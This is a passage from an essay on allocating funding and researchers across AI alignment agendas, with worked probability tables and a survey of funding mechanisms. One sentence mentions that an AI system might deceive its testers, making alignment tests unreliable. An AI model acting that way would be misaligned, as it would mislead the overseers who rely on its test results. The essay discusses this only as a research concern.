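This agreement is stronger evidence the more independent the researchers were. Suppose a problem has a 20% chance of being central to alignment, and a researcher who thinks hard about alignment settles on it 60% of the time if it is central and 20% of the time if it isn't. The table shows how confident an observer should be that the problem is central after three researchers settle on it.

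| How the three came to agree | Chance that the problem is central |
|---|---|
| Independently | 87% |
| 20% chance that they followed the same reading | 61% |
| 50% chance that they followed the same reading | 50% |
| They certainly followed the same reading | 43% |
| Independently, but five equally experienced people settled on other problems | 17% |

If the researchers all followed the same reading, their agreement counts as one opinion. Even a 20% chance that they did makes their agreement much weaker evidence. The figure in the last row is below the original 20% because the five people who looked just as hard and chose something else outweigh the three who agreed.

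Wentworth's example falls somewhere in the middle. He told AXRP that he had read "the Sequences", a series of online essays on rationality, at college, then followed MIRI's work for years and attended its summer programme in 2019. Garrabrant worked at MIRI, so the three were not independent in the sense of the first row. Wentworth replied that many other people, including some MIRI staff, had followed MIRI just as closely without coming to similar views. This makes it less likely that the reading alone explains the agreement, but it also adds to the number of people who disagree. He thinks most of them haven't yet thought about the problem for long enough. If that is assumed of everyone who disagrees, however, no amount of disagreement could weaken the argument.

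Some people who have thought about alignment for a long time disagree with each other. Wentworth's work relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different minds will tend to form the same high-level concepts because only a little information about any object carries over a distance. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), his best guess is that MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky basically rejects the hypothesis and expects AI systems to use concepts alien to humans. Wentworth puts the chance that Yudkowsky is right at about 10% to 20%.

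If abstraction is the bottleneck in alignment, more teams should work on it, but they can still use methods that don't share a weakness. The convergence argument is a reason to fund work on the problem the three chose, but it gives much less support to any one method of solving it.

### Do the models fit alignment?

Five assumptions in the models decide how much variety is worth paying for, and they don't all push the same way.

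A funder should spread its money across agendas if one success would be enough, but alignment may need several successes together. A solution might require a training method, a way to check the result and a way to control a system that fails the check. In that case, the next team should join whichever part is furthest behind, even if that part is already popular. A success is also worth less if only one developer uses it, because another company could still release an unsafe system. A second method that was cheaper or easier to adopt would therefore have some value even after the first had worked.

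The models also mostly assume that everybody can recognise a success. Alignment tests seem unreliable, particularly if a system might try to deceive its testers, and unreliable tests make extra approaches less useful. But the earlier example used one error rate for every approach, while alignment agendas differ in how reliably their results can be tested. Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, argues in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that theoretical research has more sources of ground truth than experiments that try to raise a score. Researchers can check a proof line by line, but they can't always check that its assumptions hold for a real AI system.

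A deadline favours running agendas at the same time and choosing ones that can finish soon, but nobody knows the date. One team at Coefficient Giving is planning for the possibility that transformative AI arrives within a few years, while its other AI teams hedge across different dates. The models also assume a fixed deadline, which may be wrong for alignment. If researchers found strong evidence that alignment was very hard, governments and companies might slow AI development, so the failure of some agendas could give the others more time.

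In the race models, rivals crowd into the same approaches because each wants to be the one who succeeds. Researchers who only want somebody to solve alignment have no such reason to crowd, and many people in the field say that is what they want. But they still need jobs and publications, and Wentworth complained on the AXRP podcast that universities steer researchers towards work that is easy to publish. Companies have a reason to favour methods they can use in their current products, as the inventors in Acemoglu's model favour petrol cars. So the field may neglect agendas whose benefits come later, even if nobody is racing for credit.

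Some agendas may also need a critical mass of people, and Scientist AI may have too few. Resolution says it needs "a critical mass of world-class researchers" working on several connected topics, with substantial computing resources. Such a threshold favours a few large efforts over many small ones. But nobody has measured how an agenda's chances grow with the number of people on it, and an organisation asking for staff and money has an incentive to think the threshold is high. AI agents that can do some of the research may also lower the number of people needed.

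### One more grant

A funder choosing between a crowded and a neglected agenda needs a rough estimate of what one more team would add to each. Suppose a grant can fund a team on either agenda, and that 20 teams already work on the crowded one and none on the neglected one. The crowded agenda rests on an assumption that has a 60% chance of being true. If it is true, each team has a 10% chance of success, and if it is false, they all fail. A team on the neglected agenda has a 3% chance of success whether or not the assumption is true.

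The crowded agenda already has a 53% chance of at least one success. A 21st team there helps only if the assumption is true, the other 20 teams fail and the new one succeeds, which has a chance of 0.6 × 0.9^20 × 0.1, or 0.73%. A team on the neglected agenda helps if it succeeds and the crowded agenda doesn't, which has a chance of 0.03 × 0.47, or 1.42%. The neglected agenda is therefore about twice as good a use of the money, although a team there is only half as likely to succeed as a team on the crowded one.

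The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| What changes | Points added by the crowded agenda | Points added by the neglected agenda | Better grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.73 | 1.42 | Neglected |
| The crowded agenda has 8 teams, not 20 | 2.58 | 1.97 | Crowded |
| The crowded agenda's assumption is 95% likely | 1.15 | 0.50 | Crowded |
| Both agendas depend on the same assumption | 0.73 | 0.36 | Crowded |
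| A team alone on the neglected agenda has a 1% chance | 0.73 | 0.47 | Crowded |
| The neglected agenda has a 40% chance of finishing in time | 0.73 | 0.57 | Crowded |
| A solution needs a success from both agendas | 0 | 1.58 | Neglected |

The answer changes easily, because the neglected agenda is better only if the crowded one has at least 12 teams, the assumption behind the crowded one has less than about a 78% chance of being true, and a team on the neglected agenda has more than about a 1.5% chance of success. A funder who can't tell whether the two agendas share that assumption should choose the neglected one if there is more than about a 35% chance that they don't.

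People who accept the same model can therefore want very different portfolios. Wentworth is 80% to 90% confident in natural abstractions. With these numbers, a funder that confident in the crowded agenda's assumption would fund the 21st team, while one who gave the assumption a 50% chance or less would fund the outsider. They would resolve more of their disagreement by arguing about the assumption than about the value of diversity.

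The size of the grant matters too. Suppose a team alone on the neglected agenda has a 1% chance of success but five teams together have a 15% chance. A grant for one team should then go to the crowded agenda. A grant for five teams would add about 3.0 percentage points if spent on the crowded agenda and 7.1 if spent on the neglected one. A funder who makes only small grants could therefore reject the neglected agenda for years and be right about each grant.

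### A funder and a researcher need different advice

A funder can choose grants by what they would add to the whole field, without balancing its own portfolio. If others already pay for most of the work on one agenda, a small funder can sensibly put all its money into another. A large funder, such as Coefficient Giving, also has to consider how its grants will change what others do.

Rival agendas can share a funding risk. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Austin Chen, 2026) puts the chance of an AI crash first on a list of questions for a strategy meeting. Chen suspects that the wealth of the field's main donors depends heavily on AI companies. If those companies lost most of their value, agendas with nothing else in common could lose their funding at the same time. One commenter quoted Claude's estimate of a 10% chance of such a crash within two years, and would have guessed higher.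 Another suggested that a crash might not matter much, because money for AI safety would be worth less after one. That is plausible if a crash slowed AI development, but rebuilding the field afterwards would take time.

A researcher has one career and can't spread it over ten agendas, so they should work where they would add most. In the grant example, a team on the neglected agenda adds about twice as much as a typical team on the crowded one. Someone who would be three times as good as a typical researcher on the crowded agenda should therefore stay there, and specialising in this way is not a failure to diversify. Researchers usually know more than a funder about what they are good at, but less about how many others are about to make the same choice.

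For this reason, giving everyone the same advice at once can cause problems. In October the careers charity 80,000 Hours (2026) told staff at AI companies to reassess whether their project was still their best opportunity, and to move immediately if it wasn't. Each person might be right to move, but a hundred people with the same information might all move to the same project. If the 20 teams in the example could all change agenda, moving eight to the neglected one would be best, raising the chance of at least one success from 53% to 55%. If all 20 moved, the chance would fall to 46%.

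Researchers who follow their own judgement will choose different agendas only if their judgements differ. If they all trained with the same mentors, they could each follow their own judgement and still end up on one agenda.

### What a funder can do about it

Funders can commission work that no one is doing. Coefficient Giving says part of its job is to help create organisations that it thinks should exist but don't. Its *Project Tailwind* (2026) invites founders to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". Governments can do this too. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which announced its first 60 grants when total funding reached £27 million. In Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*, Mia Glaese of OpenAI, which helps fund the programme, calls for "independent teams testing different assumptions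 and approaches".

The objection is that agendas may be neglected because they are bad. A funder's list of gaps also reflects its own view of the problem, so work outside that view won't appear on the list. Krakovna suggested addressing the second difficulty by rejecting the poor proposals and choosing among the rest by lottery. That would reduce the influence of reviewers' preferences, but the winners could be no more varied than the applicants, and Refine had trouble attracting varied applicants.

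Funders can also pay in stages, as Klein recommended for weapons. The history of Timaeus, which studies how training data shapes what a model learns, is an example:

- In August 2023, four people who give away money through the platform Manifund provided its first $143,000.
- In January 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,557,000, according to Longterm Wiki's *Timaeus — Operating Expenses*.
- In 2026 it merged with Resolution, which had a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

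Twenty first grants of that size would cost $2.9 million, less than 2% of the grant to Resolution, so a funder could make many of them for every large one. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) values its early stake in Timaeus at $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million total it has given away in this way. But the valuation is based on how much money others later put in, not on progress on alignment, and Manifund picked its examples with hindsight in an appeal for donations.

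Early results are harder to judge in alignment than in weapons development. A prototype can show that an aircraft design is poor, but a year of funding for a small alignment team may show only that its members work hard and write clearly. Later stages can have the same problem. Resolution's grant has a base of $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on its success in hiring and its need for computing power. Those are good tests of whether it can spend the money, but not of whether its research is working. Requiring early results could also push teams towards quick, safe projects, which would defeat the purpose if the neglected agendas are the slow ones.

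A third option is to involve people with different beliefs, which in Acemoglu's model partly corrects a market's neglect of later technologies. Manifund gives individuals budgets to grant as they choose, and its 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025. It argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional's last $100,000, because each person knows about projects that others haven't noticed. Regranting also saves large funders' time. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its work, so it has a reason to prefer one large grant to a hundred small ones, regardless of their merits.

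A funding platform can also preserve its evaluators' disagreements. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes one that expects to give about $20 million in its first round. Each evaluator draws a curve for each applicant showing the value of giving it another dollar, and the evaluators then take turns giving to the best remaining option on their own curves. This lets a project get money if one evaluator loves it and the others dislike it, even though its average score would be low. Mowshowitz, one of the evaluators, acknowledges that people could game the process to some extent, but says it would be obvious.

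However, different people don't always have different beliefs. Manifund says that many of its best regrantors have worked at AI companies, and they may share their colleagues' assumptions. Optimists can also draw people into agendas that don't merit the effort, as optimistic scientists can in Acemoglu's model. A funder could check for this by asking each regrantor or evaluator how likely the main shared assumptions are to be true. If the answers are similar, the group will probably add little variety, whatever its members' backgrounds.

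Paying runners-up encourages researchers to check one another's results, but in Dasgupta and Maskin's model it also makes rivals' projects more alike. A funder who wants variety should therefore pay runners-up more if they used a different method from the winner's.

Failures can also be worth funding. Resolution says it wants either to make progress towards more reliable alignment or to find the obstacles that make it hard. According to a job advertisement reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, Resolution's new chief operating officer will have to work out how to sustain "a culture of celebrating negative research results". In the grant example, a convincing finding that the crowded agenda's assumption was false would free 20 teams that would otherwise all fail. If they moved to the neglected agenda, where each would have a 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one would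 succeed would rise from zero to 46%.

Rewarding informative failures is difficult because a funder can't easily tell them from half-hearted attempts, and researchers who are paid either way may try less hard. The funder could reward only researchers who state in advance which assumption they will test and what result would count against it. Teams would then have a reason to test the assumptions their own agendas depend on, though those with the most to lose would probably be the last to apply.
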